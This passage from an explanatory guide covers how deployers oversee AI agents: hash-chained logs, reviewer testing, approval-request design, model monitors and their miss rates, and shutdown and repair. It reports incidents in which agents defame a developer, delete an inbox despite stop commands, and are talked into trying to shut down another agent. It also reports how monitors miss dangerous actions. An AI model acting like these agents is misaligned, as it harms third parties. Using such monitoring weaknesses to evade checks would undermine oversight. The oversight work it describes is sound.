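The copy held by the secretary is essential. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries in ten places, and a plain hash chain exposed the edits and deletions in nine of them. It missed those in the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Sealing the entries in batches, each with its own hash, exposed the tampering in all ten places.

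Even the batches could not expose a forked log, in which the deployer keeps two complete histories and shows a different one to each person. Detecting one required publishing the batch hashes, which the researchers did on a public blockchain for an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider a chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal checks. A blockchain becomes useful when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on someone neutral to hold the hashes. Most people whom a blogging agent might harm would have no such agreement with its deployer. Shambaugh, for example, had no dealings with Rathbun's deployer before the attack. In Leah's case, it is probably enough for a secretary whom the members trust to hold the hashes.

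An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the recorded entries since the secretary received the last hash, but the log may still be incomplete. If the agent found a way to send email without the relay, the email would be missing from the log and the chain would still be intact. Leah can look for gaps by comparing the log with records she does not control, such as the mail provider's list of sent messages or the commits on GitHub.

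The chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written. Someone who takes over the logging machine can write false entries from then on, and the chain will protect them just as it protects true ones. An entry that reads "Leah approved" is stronger evidence if it carries a digital signature that only her login can produce for that exact text.

### Using the log

An ordinary script can turn the log into a daily summary with the number of posts, emails, errors and blocked attempts, plus any changes to the instruction files. The summary is most useful alongside the agent's own report. If the agent reports that it drafted answers to all six members who wrote in but the log contains only four drafts, Leah knows to check what happened to the other two.

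Software can make the same comparison for longer reports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which has a language model check each claim in a report against the records of the work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. FaithDetector needs complete records and can make mistakes, so Leah should use it to choose which reports to check.

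Alerts are for events that shouldn't wait for the daily summary. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, guidance from a company that sells workplace AI, recommends alerts for new or changed schedules, unexpected bursts of changes, a jump in refused actions, and runs that depart from the normal pattern. Leah could also set alerts for her agent's first message to a new address and its first attempt to contact a new website. If the agent normally drafts three emails a day, an alert at ten drafts would rarely interrupt her.

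Alerts like these detect unusual amounts and destinations, so they would probably have missed the attack on Shambaugh, which was unusual only in its content.

Suppose a post wrongly announces that the greenhouse will close in January. Leah works backwards through the log from the upload to the model call that produced the draft, and then to the inputs to that call. One input is a memory note, and its log entry lists the source as an email from a stranger eleven days earlier. She can then search for everything else the agent did with that note in its context, which might turn up two more drafts and a reply to a member.

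This search is much easier if the log has separate fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that applied to it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers designed both the failure and the searches, but searching a long log for a common word often returns many irrelevant matches.

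### How long to keep it

Most blogging agents face no legal minimum for logging. The exception is agents that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, for instance because they rank job applicants. From December 2027, these systems must record events automatically, and their deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act does not require any specific protection against tampering, such as hash chains.

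Data protection law, however, gives deployers reason to log less and delete logs sooner. Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, and its British counterpart, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. A full log of an agent that reads email contains everything strangers wrote to it, so it may be the most sensitive file the deployer has.

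An organisation can refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim, which justifies keeping some records but not all. In England, a defamation claim must normally start within a year of publication, and a negligence claim over damaged property within six years. Leah might keep the full text of emails and web pages for 90 days, and the times, actions and results for 13 months. If someone complains, she should stop deleting anything relevant, because a court may draw its own conclusions from missing records. Shah and Kathrotia add that the source text of a memory note must be kept as long as the note, or nobody can trace where the note came from.

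Deleting an entry would normally break the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by putting only the hash of each text in the chain and storing the encrypted text separately. Leah can later destroy the text or its decryption key, and the chain can still be verified. They do not promise that this counts as deletion under the GDPR, since the remaining times and labels may identify a person. A plain hash of something short, such as an email address, is also weak protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend hashes that also depend on a secret key.

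### Tracing an agent from outside

People can learn from a log only if they have access to it. Shambaugh had the public record of what Rathbun did on GitHub, but not the name of the agent's owner. In a post on The Shamblog, he called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing them to their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agent IDs and identity binding. An agent ID would identify one running agent and could link any helper agents to the agent that created them. Identity binding would connect the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Internet addresses can't reliably do either, because they change and several users can share one.

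The main objection is that people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unpopular ideas. A database of owners could leak, and attackers could use an ID to pick out an agent that handles money. They reply that an agent can be bound to a name without making the name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when the law requires, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

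China has built a national system on this principle. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the company and state bodies involved, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's identities, and the State Information Center records which agents belong to each pseudonym. Neither agency can link a person to an agent on its own. The websites and companies that deal with the agent see neither record, and an investigator has to compel both agencies to find the owner.

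He and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical barrier stops a state from compelling both, but they say doing so would at least leave a procedural record at two agencies. That record protects people only if an independent court can act on it, and the paper leaves open whether China has such a court. The system can also identify the wrong person if someone registers an agent in another person's name. The paper appeared in July, before the planned launch, and contains no results from use.

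China has also published seven guidance standards for connecting agents, including what Cao (2026) calls digital ID cards in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. Wang and Xia (2026) reported for the state broadcaster, in *给"AI"发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, that China had issued just over 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries by late July. That is far fewer than the millions of new agents a week that OpenClaw's foundation claims.

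The deployers whom victims most need to find are the least likely to register voluntarily. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to matter most, because a site can make identification a condition of having an account. GitHub could require a verified owner for every automated account without displaying the owner's name. But an agent can sign up as a person, and tests for telling agents from people are unreliable. A victim can already ask a court to make a platform disclose the information it holds about a user, but the platform may have only a disposable email address.

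A deployer can stay anonymous and still be reachable. When Shambaugh was looking for Rathbun's owner, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name. If a deployer provided a contact address that a person reads, a victim could use the same method to confirm that they had reached someone who could take a post down, although they would still have no one to sue.

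## Making human review effective

A log can show Leah what her agent did, and a publication hold lets her stop a post before anyone sees it. Neither helps if she approves everything in the queue. Oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and power to change what the agent does, and sometimes uses that power.

The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to spot anomalies, interpret output, guard against the habit of trusting a machine, and override or reverse what it does, among other abilities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists these abilities and adds that such frameworks contain little about whether a real person can manage all this at every decision. Deployers have to test whether their reviewers can.

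### Testing a reviewer

An outsider, such as an insurer or the greenhouse committee, could test each condition using the agent's log and a short trial.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Pick ten past approvals, ask the reviewer what each one changed and for whom, and compare the answers with the log | The reviewer can repeat the agent's summary but can't name the recipient |
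| Time | Multiply the number of requests by the time it takes to read one, and compare the total with the hours available | The reviewer approved a 1,100-word post after eight seconds |
| Skill | Plant errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewer catches | The reviewer approves most of them |
| Power | Have the reviewer reject a harmless action and stop the agent, then check in the log that both worked | The action goes ahead, or the reviewer has to ask somebody's permission |
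| Use of that power | Count the rejections and corrections over several months | There are none in hundreds of requests |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these figures to obtain, but it is easy to misread. A rate of zero is correct if every request was harmless, and a reviewer can reach 5% by rejecting requests at random, which provides no oversight. Planted errors are more informative because the tester knows which requests should be rejected.

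The club's secretary could add ten deliberately faulty drafts to Leah's queue over two months. One might contain an invented quotation from the chair, another a member's phone number. The upload program keeps a list of these drafts and refuses to publish them even if Leah approves them. Catching all ten would be encouraging but not conclusive, because someone who misses a quarter of such faults would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Knowing about the test will probably make Leah read more carefully, which is useful but makes the result a less accurate measure of how she usually reviews.

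### What reviewers do in practice

Most of the published data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

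Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". An increase of four percentage points fits either reading. Neither applies easily to an unattended agent, since people can't interrupt something they aren't watching.

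Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and individuals had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% for those on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The share must be much higher for an agent whose job is to publish posts and answer mail.

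When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People evidently push back on some kinds of request, though they may reject a plan only because they wanted a different result.

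An approval rate of 97% could be appropriate if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with a planted error. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

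The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue explains the drop, but not why testers approved more than four-fifths of the commands while they were still fresh. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer responsible for a live database might do better. The experiment also supported a product decision Anthropic wanted to make, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

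Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some where automatic approval was on, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script doesn't show what is in the script.

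*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that a model had escalated. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

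The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, compared with 53.9% in the group with the model and only about 40% in the group with standing rules. The model escalated all seven excessive actions, but people then approved them 46% of the time. In the group with standing rules, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group.

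One of those actions was to post publicly that the user was travelling. About a fifth of the first group approved it, as did nearly half of those in the third group who saw the request.

Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, so some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to check the flight. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes that comparison less reliable. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, so asking reviewers how much control they feel can't replace testing them with planted errors.

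### What an approval request should show

An action can look harmless on its own and still complete something the deployer has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A stranger's instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

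The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
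| The details, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information made the biggest difference. Rearranging the log seemed to help further, but the results are also statistically consistent with no improvement from that step. Even with the best version, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Reviewers are likely to be less alert in a real queue, where weeks may pass without a problem.

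Hossain and colleagues' best-performing version quotes the user's own restriction, shows the exact action, states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one sentence, and links that sentence to the recorded evidence. The facts come from software that records what the agent did, never from the agent's description. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but an agent can depart from a plan after someone approves it.

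For Leah, a poor request would be "Run the publishing step for draft 17?" A better one might read:

> Approving this will publish a 240-word post on the public greenhouse blog and email it to 60 subscribers at once. The post accuses the treasurer of misusing the club's money. The claim comes from an email address that the agent had not seen before yesterday. Your rule is "Never accuse a member of anything." You can delete the page but not the emails.

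The full draft would follow underneath. Leah may not have realised that publishing a page also sends 60 emails, and she wouldn't learn that from reading the draft. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends reviewing an agent's actions separately from the code it writes. The same separation makes sense for a blog, because a good post can still go to the wrong people.

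Reviewers who are given a clear summary may stop checking anything it leaves out. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to find forbidden combinations detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Reviewers who relied on it would have had no warning about the rest. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version of the full record, so one sentence may not be enough to explain a complicated history.

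### Choosing which actions to review

Suppose a garden centre's agent answers customers and updates the website, taking 1,000 actions a month, and five of them are bad. The best version in the experiment had a median time of 33 seconds. At that rate, a manager would need just over nine hours to approve all 1,000 actions.

**Approving every action** gives the manager a chance to stop all five bad requests, but the 995 good ones make them harder to notice. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and concludes that a system that escalates more can be less safe, because each request tires the reviewer a little. This result comes from modelling rather than an experiment on people, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured over a session. The agent also has to wait for each answer, so it can do very little overnight.

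**Approving by risk class** means the manager reviews only certain kinds of action. The agent reads and drafts freely, waits for approval before it sends or publishes, and can never issue a refund. If 150 of the 1,000 actions reach the outside world, reviewing them takes about 83 minutes. This saves effort only if the manager is willing to settle some questions in advance, and most of Yan's participants were unwilling to do that. The classes also have to reflect consequences. In the invoice example, copying data into a file might count as low-risk and the auditor as an approved recipient, but the combination would still break the user's rule.

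**Random sampling** means that software picks actions for review in a way the agent can't predict. It usually happens afterwards, so it measures how often the agent goes wrong rather than preventing harm. If 1% of actions are bad, each has a 99% chance of being fine, and the probability of finding at least one bad action in a sample is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63 for 100 actions, and 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95 for 300.

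A manager who reviews a sample of 300 actions and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's actions are bad. To be as confident that fewer than one in a thousand are bad, the manager would have to review about 3,000. Sampling is a good way to find common faults, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous post.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action. If the manager noticed only 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 63% to 13% with 100 reviews, and from 95% to about a third with 300. Someone examining a sample should do better than someone clicking through prompts in the middle of a job. Still, reading 100 actions properly may be more useful than skimming 300.

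In **automated monitoring with escalation**, software checks every action and passes the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of good ones.

| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 995 | 19.9 | 975.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 24.4 | 975.6 |

The manager receives about 24 alerts and can review them in less than a quarter of an hour, instead of nine hours. But only 4 or 5 of the alerts are real, so the manager learns to expect the next one to be false. If the manager approved the action in 46% of the real alerts, as people did with the model's escalations in Yan's experiment, about half of the bad actions would still go ahead.

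Here is how the methods compare for the garden centre:

| Method | Time per month | Bad actions that reach the manager | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 9 hours | All 5, beforehand | Attention fades |
| Approve outside actions only | 83 minutes | Those in the risky class, beforehand | Harmless-looking steps can combine into a harmful result |
| Sample 100 at random | 55 minutes | One every two months on average, afterwards | The harm has already happened |
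| Monitor and escalate | 13 minutes | 4 or 5, beforehand | The manager never sees what the monitor misses |

The garden centre can combine these methods. The manager could approve anything that accuses someone or can't be undone, let a monitor check the rest, and read a small random sample of the actions it didn't flag, because reviewing only the alerts can't reveal what the monitor missed. In this example only about one unflagged action in 2,000 is bad, so the manager should also plant errors to test the monitor, as the secretary did to test Leah.

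### Using one model to check another

Anthropic's auto mode is a well-documented example of such a monitor. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, and sends other actions, such as commands and web requests, to a second model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, because they may contain a stranger's instructions.

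The monitor's quick first pass gives only a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a second, slower check. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not give permission to overwrite a project's history.

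When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the harness hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if there is no user interface. An unattended agent needs a rule like this, or it could keep trying variations until one gets through.

Tests by outsiders have had mixed results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an early stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were file edits, which the harness never sent to the monitor. Later, the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the monitor with synthetic cases. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the monitor, and its miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%.

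The difference between 7% and 81% mostly shows how much a monitor's score depends on the test cases, and neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. A deployer should therefore test a monitor on the mistakes its own agent might make. A check designed to stop dangerous commands may miss a false quotation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

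Monitors may also become less effective as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published findings on this on 2 December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

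A monitor's catch rate can go out of date when the provider changes the agent's model, even if the monitor stays the same, so deployers have reason to repeat the planted tests after each change. A long record without alerts may mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor missed its misbehavior. Limits such as withholding a password or capping the number of messages work even if the monitor misses something. If an action can't be undone, a monitor should add to human approval instead of replacing it.

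### Objections to relying on people

Some critics suspect that companies put a human in the loop mainly to have someone to blame. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warned that when several parties could have prevented a harm, one may be held responsible even though it could not reasonably have done so. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have few of the tools they need for it.

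Suppose the garden centre tells a weekend assistant to approve 400 replies a day while also working at the till. Reading them at 33 seconds each would take more than three and a half hours. When a harmful reply gets through, the manager can point to the assistant's click. The time test shows that the workload is too high before anything goes wrong, and the log shows it afterwards. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or company to answer for every uncompensated harm that an agent directly causes. The garden centre can be that party, since it set the workload. The objection is a good reason to distrust an approval button as proof of oversight, but it has less force against a reviewer who passes the tests. Leah has no subordinate to blame, because she is both the deployer and the reviewer.

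A second objection is that people can't keep up with agents and that trying to do so makes them worse at oversight, or as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link AI use to lost skills and weaker critical thinking, but some of that evidence is early and comes from tasks such as essay writing rather than supervising agents.

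In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate people, and skipped ahead when they disagreed with what it did. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervising the agent helped people avoid the tricks but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Anthropic replies that oversight requires being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. It argues that laws requiring approval of each step would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the testers supports the point. The reply leaves out that someone has to be watching to step in, and nobody watches an unattended agent unless the deployer arranges it.

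The deployer of a blogging agent can also slow it down. A greenhouse blog loses nothing if the agent writes only as many posts as Leah can read, whereas a programmer wants a coding assistant to work as fast as possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and keep their skills in use. Leah could share the queue with another member in alternate weeks and write one post a month herself, which would also keep her informed about the greenhouse.

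The most radical objection is that nobody should build fully autonomous agents at all. Mitchell and other researchers argued this in 2025 on the ground that risk increases with autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reply that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what an agent is capable of. They define five levels by the role left to the user. The same model could run Leah's blog at any of them:

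| Level | User's role | On the greenhouse blog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Leah writes the post, and the agent suggests a headline when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and Leah can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks Leah for facts and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does all the work, and Leah approves the post before it appears |
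| 5 | Observer | The agent publishes, and Leah watches what it does |

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act. Agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day without supervision and do little harm. Leah's permission table limits agency.

This reply shows that nobody has to supervise a model less because it is more capable, but not that level 5 is acceptable for a particular task. Many people will also never choose a level of autonomy deliberately, because they will keep the default or pick whatever interrupts them least. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code subscriptions. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

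Leah's publication rule puts her at level 4 for drafts that name someone and close to level 5 for the rest. The case against full autonomy is strongest for irreversible actions that could seriously hurt someone else. An agent should not take such actions on its own, because both people and monitors have missed many dangerous actions in tests.

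## Stopping the agent and repairing harm

Some harmful actions will get past both reviewers and monitors. The deployer then has to stop the agent quickly, keep the records that explain what it did, and make amends to the people it harmed.

### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

After trying an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected it to her real inbox in February 2026 and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages rapidly, and she could not stop it from her phone, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that the agent had lost her instruction when the harness compressed the conversation, and carried on despite repeated commands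 to stop.

The model receives "stop" as ordinary text and, depending on the harness's settings, may not receive it until the current run ends. Some harnesses recognise a special stop command and end the run themselves, which is more reliable, but the next scheduled job will still start.

An agent may be unable to stop even after it agrees to. Ash kept replying after announcing that it was done, because it could not mute the channel. Shapira and colleagues report that, in the same dispute, Ash spent over an hour promising to leave the chat server. When its owner told it that the server was Ash's own, it immediately agreed to stay.

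Strangers can also misuse a stop command that works by chat. The researcher who posed as Ash's owner got it to accept a shutdown request. Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that he could edit. When he added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash responded by emailing another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. A deployer therefore needs controls that do not pass through the model.

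### The shutdown order

For an agent that publishes, a sensible order is:

1. Suspend the publishing credentials. Posts and emails do most of the harm to other people, and the deployer can usually cut them off from a phone. Leah would switch off her upload program and mail relay. If she stopped only the agent, the upload program could still release drafts from its 12-hour queue.
2. Disable the schedules, including any setting that restarts the harness automatically. Otherwise the agent may start again minutes after she stops it.
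3. Revoke the other tokens, such as the model key and the mailbox password. Anyone who has copied a token can keep using it after the agent stops. Some services drop a revoked token from their list, so she should take a screenshot of the list first.
4. Stop the process, along with every other program under the agent's user account, including any background scripts like Ash's.
5. Copy the machine and the logs. A running agent keeps changing its files, so the copy comes after the stop.
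6. Clean up, which includes deleting bad memories, restoring lost files and rebuilding the machine. Any of these can destroy evidence, so they come last.

Leah can hide the harmful post as soon as the first step is complete, because the agent can no longer put it back. She needs a login separate from the agent's to do that. She should suspend the agent's accounts rather than delete them, since deleting an account may also erase its history.

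OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a different order. The deployer first stops the process, then closes the gateway to the outside network, restricts who can message the agent, replaces the credentials, reviews the logs and collects evidence. The guidance is for a suspected break-in, when an intruder may still be using the gateway. Stopping the process first was also right for Yue, whose agent was destroying something while she watched. But a deployer who is away from the machine can often reach the publishing site sooner than the machine.

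Leah should copy the agent's records before restarting the machine. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a folder under /tmp, which many Linux systems empty when they restart. The session transcripts are in a different folder, so she has to copy both folders. She should also save the instruction and memory files, the list of jobs, and the versions of the harness and model. If her server host can pause the machine and save its working memory, that preserves more than an ordinary shutdown. She should keep the copy in storage the agent never had credentials for.

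### A stop that other people can use

Yue could stop her agent from only one place, and she happened to be close enough to run there. Leah might be asleep or on a plane when hers needs stopping, so the club's secretary should have a login that can switch off the upload program and the agent but can't publish, read the mail or start anything. Leah could use her lapse rule to switch off the agent. If the secretary's command writes an old date into the renewal file, the script will shut the agent down within minutes.

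They should rehearse with a harmless draft in the queue. The secretary follows the written instructions from her phone, without calling Leah, and they time her. They may find that a site sends its login code to Leah's phone, or that the operating system restarts the gateway as soon as the secretary stops it. They should then watch the log for a full day, because a nightly job won't show up within the hour.

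Deployers need to retest the stop procedure after each update to the harness. For example, emptying HEARTBEAT.md no longer stopped the heartbeat after OpenClaw's August release.

Giving more people the power to stop the agent means more false alarms, like the one that led Flux's owner to take it down. If a stop is easy to reverse, a greenhouse blog loses a day's posts to a false alarm, so the secretary shouldn't have to be certain before she stops the agent.

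### What MJ Rathbun's deployer did

When the agent reported that people had reacted badly to its attack on Shambaugh, the deployer replied, "you should act more professional". The reply contained no instruction to remove the post, correct it or leave Shambaugh alone. It may have prompted the apology, though nobody can check that now. The accusation stayed online, and Shambaugh had to answer it himself. He wrote on The Shamblog that he feared a future employer would ask a chatbot to review his application and the chatbot would find the post and repeat it.

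The agent ran for six more days, submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction, so he publicly asked the owner to come forward. He pointed out that no central company could shut such an agent down, because it runs on free software on somebody's own machine. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, published while the agent was still active, reports that he cited Brandolini's law, the observation that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one.

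The delay also damaged the evidence. A commenter on The Shamblog reported that people had filled the agent's blog and code repository with attempted prompt injections and a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. Since the agent could rewrite its own instruction file, the version the deployer published days later may differ from the one the agent was using when it wrote the attack. A copy of the file saved that day would have shown whether it had changed.

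The anonymous statement helped by giving Shambaugh the instruction file and a description of the setup. But he could not verify it or hold a named person to it, and he called its apology half-hearted. The deployer had some reason to stay anonymous, given how angry people were. Shambaugh had found clues to the deployer's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A lawyer could have passed messages between the two without revealing the deployer's name.

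Finally, the deployer deleted the machine. According to the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" and the deletion had left its "internal structure unrecoverable". This met Shambaugh's request for a shutdown, but it probably also destroyed the only copies of the SOUL.md history he had asked to see, the session transcripts and the list of jobs.

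In a statement extracted on Hacker News, the deployer assumes that changes in the instruction file came from "configuration drift" after the agent's time on Moltbook. The transcripts could have confirmed or refuted this, and might also have cleared the deployer of ordering the attack. Switching the machine off and keeping its disk would have stopped the agent just as well, probably for a few dollars a month. The remaining evidence is mostly the public activity on GitHub.

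### Correcting the text and keeping the evidence

Before changing a harmful post, the deployer should save a copy of the page, the original file, and any replies, and record the page's address and the time of saving. These records should be private, because a public web archive would keep the post in circulation. The deployer can then put a short correction at the same address, so that anyone who follows an old link finds it.

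Deleting a file on GitHub leaves the earlier version in the project's history. Leah can make the repository private straight away and remove the text from its history once she has a complete copy. She can't recall copies that other people have made.

A correction has to explain what was wrong. When Ars Technica withdrew its story with the invented quotations, it said the story did not meet its standards. Some readers took this to mean the facts about the agent were wrong, and Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason, according to The Shamblog. But a notice that repeats an accusation in detail spreads it further. If Leah's agent had accused the club's treasurer of theft, she might write, "On 1 December this blog falsely accused a club member of taking money. An AI agent wrote the post and nobody checked it."

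The treasurer should decide whether the notice names them. Naming them clears them with everyone who read the post but also tells other people about the accusation. The person harmed may want the original to stay public. Shambaugh, for example, quoted the attack on his own blog and wanted the agent's account kept as a record. Most private people would probably prefer to have the text removed.

Leah should tell the treasurer before anyone else does, then send the correction through every channel that carried the post, using the log to identify the recipients. The messages should come from her, with her name and a phone number, and the agent should not write any of them.

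In English law, promptly offering to correct a defamatory post can help protect the deployer. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer in writing to correct the statement, apologise and pay compensation. If the person complaining refuses, the offer is usually a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory. A deployer who never read the post has a fair chance of relying on this defence, but should take legal advice before making an offer, because an accepted offer is binding.

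### Notification duties

Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, so a false accusation is not in itself a breach. An agent that publishes a member's bank details or sends private emails to a stranger, as Ash did, would normally cause one. Accidental deletion can count too, so a business whose agent wiped an inbox full of customers' messages might have to report it.

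| Who must tell whom | When | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data controller tells the regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Data controller tells the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system tells the provider, then the authorities | A serious incident under the EU's AI Act | Immediately |
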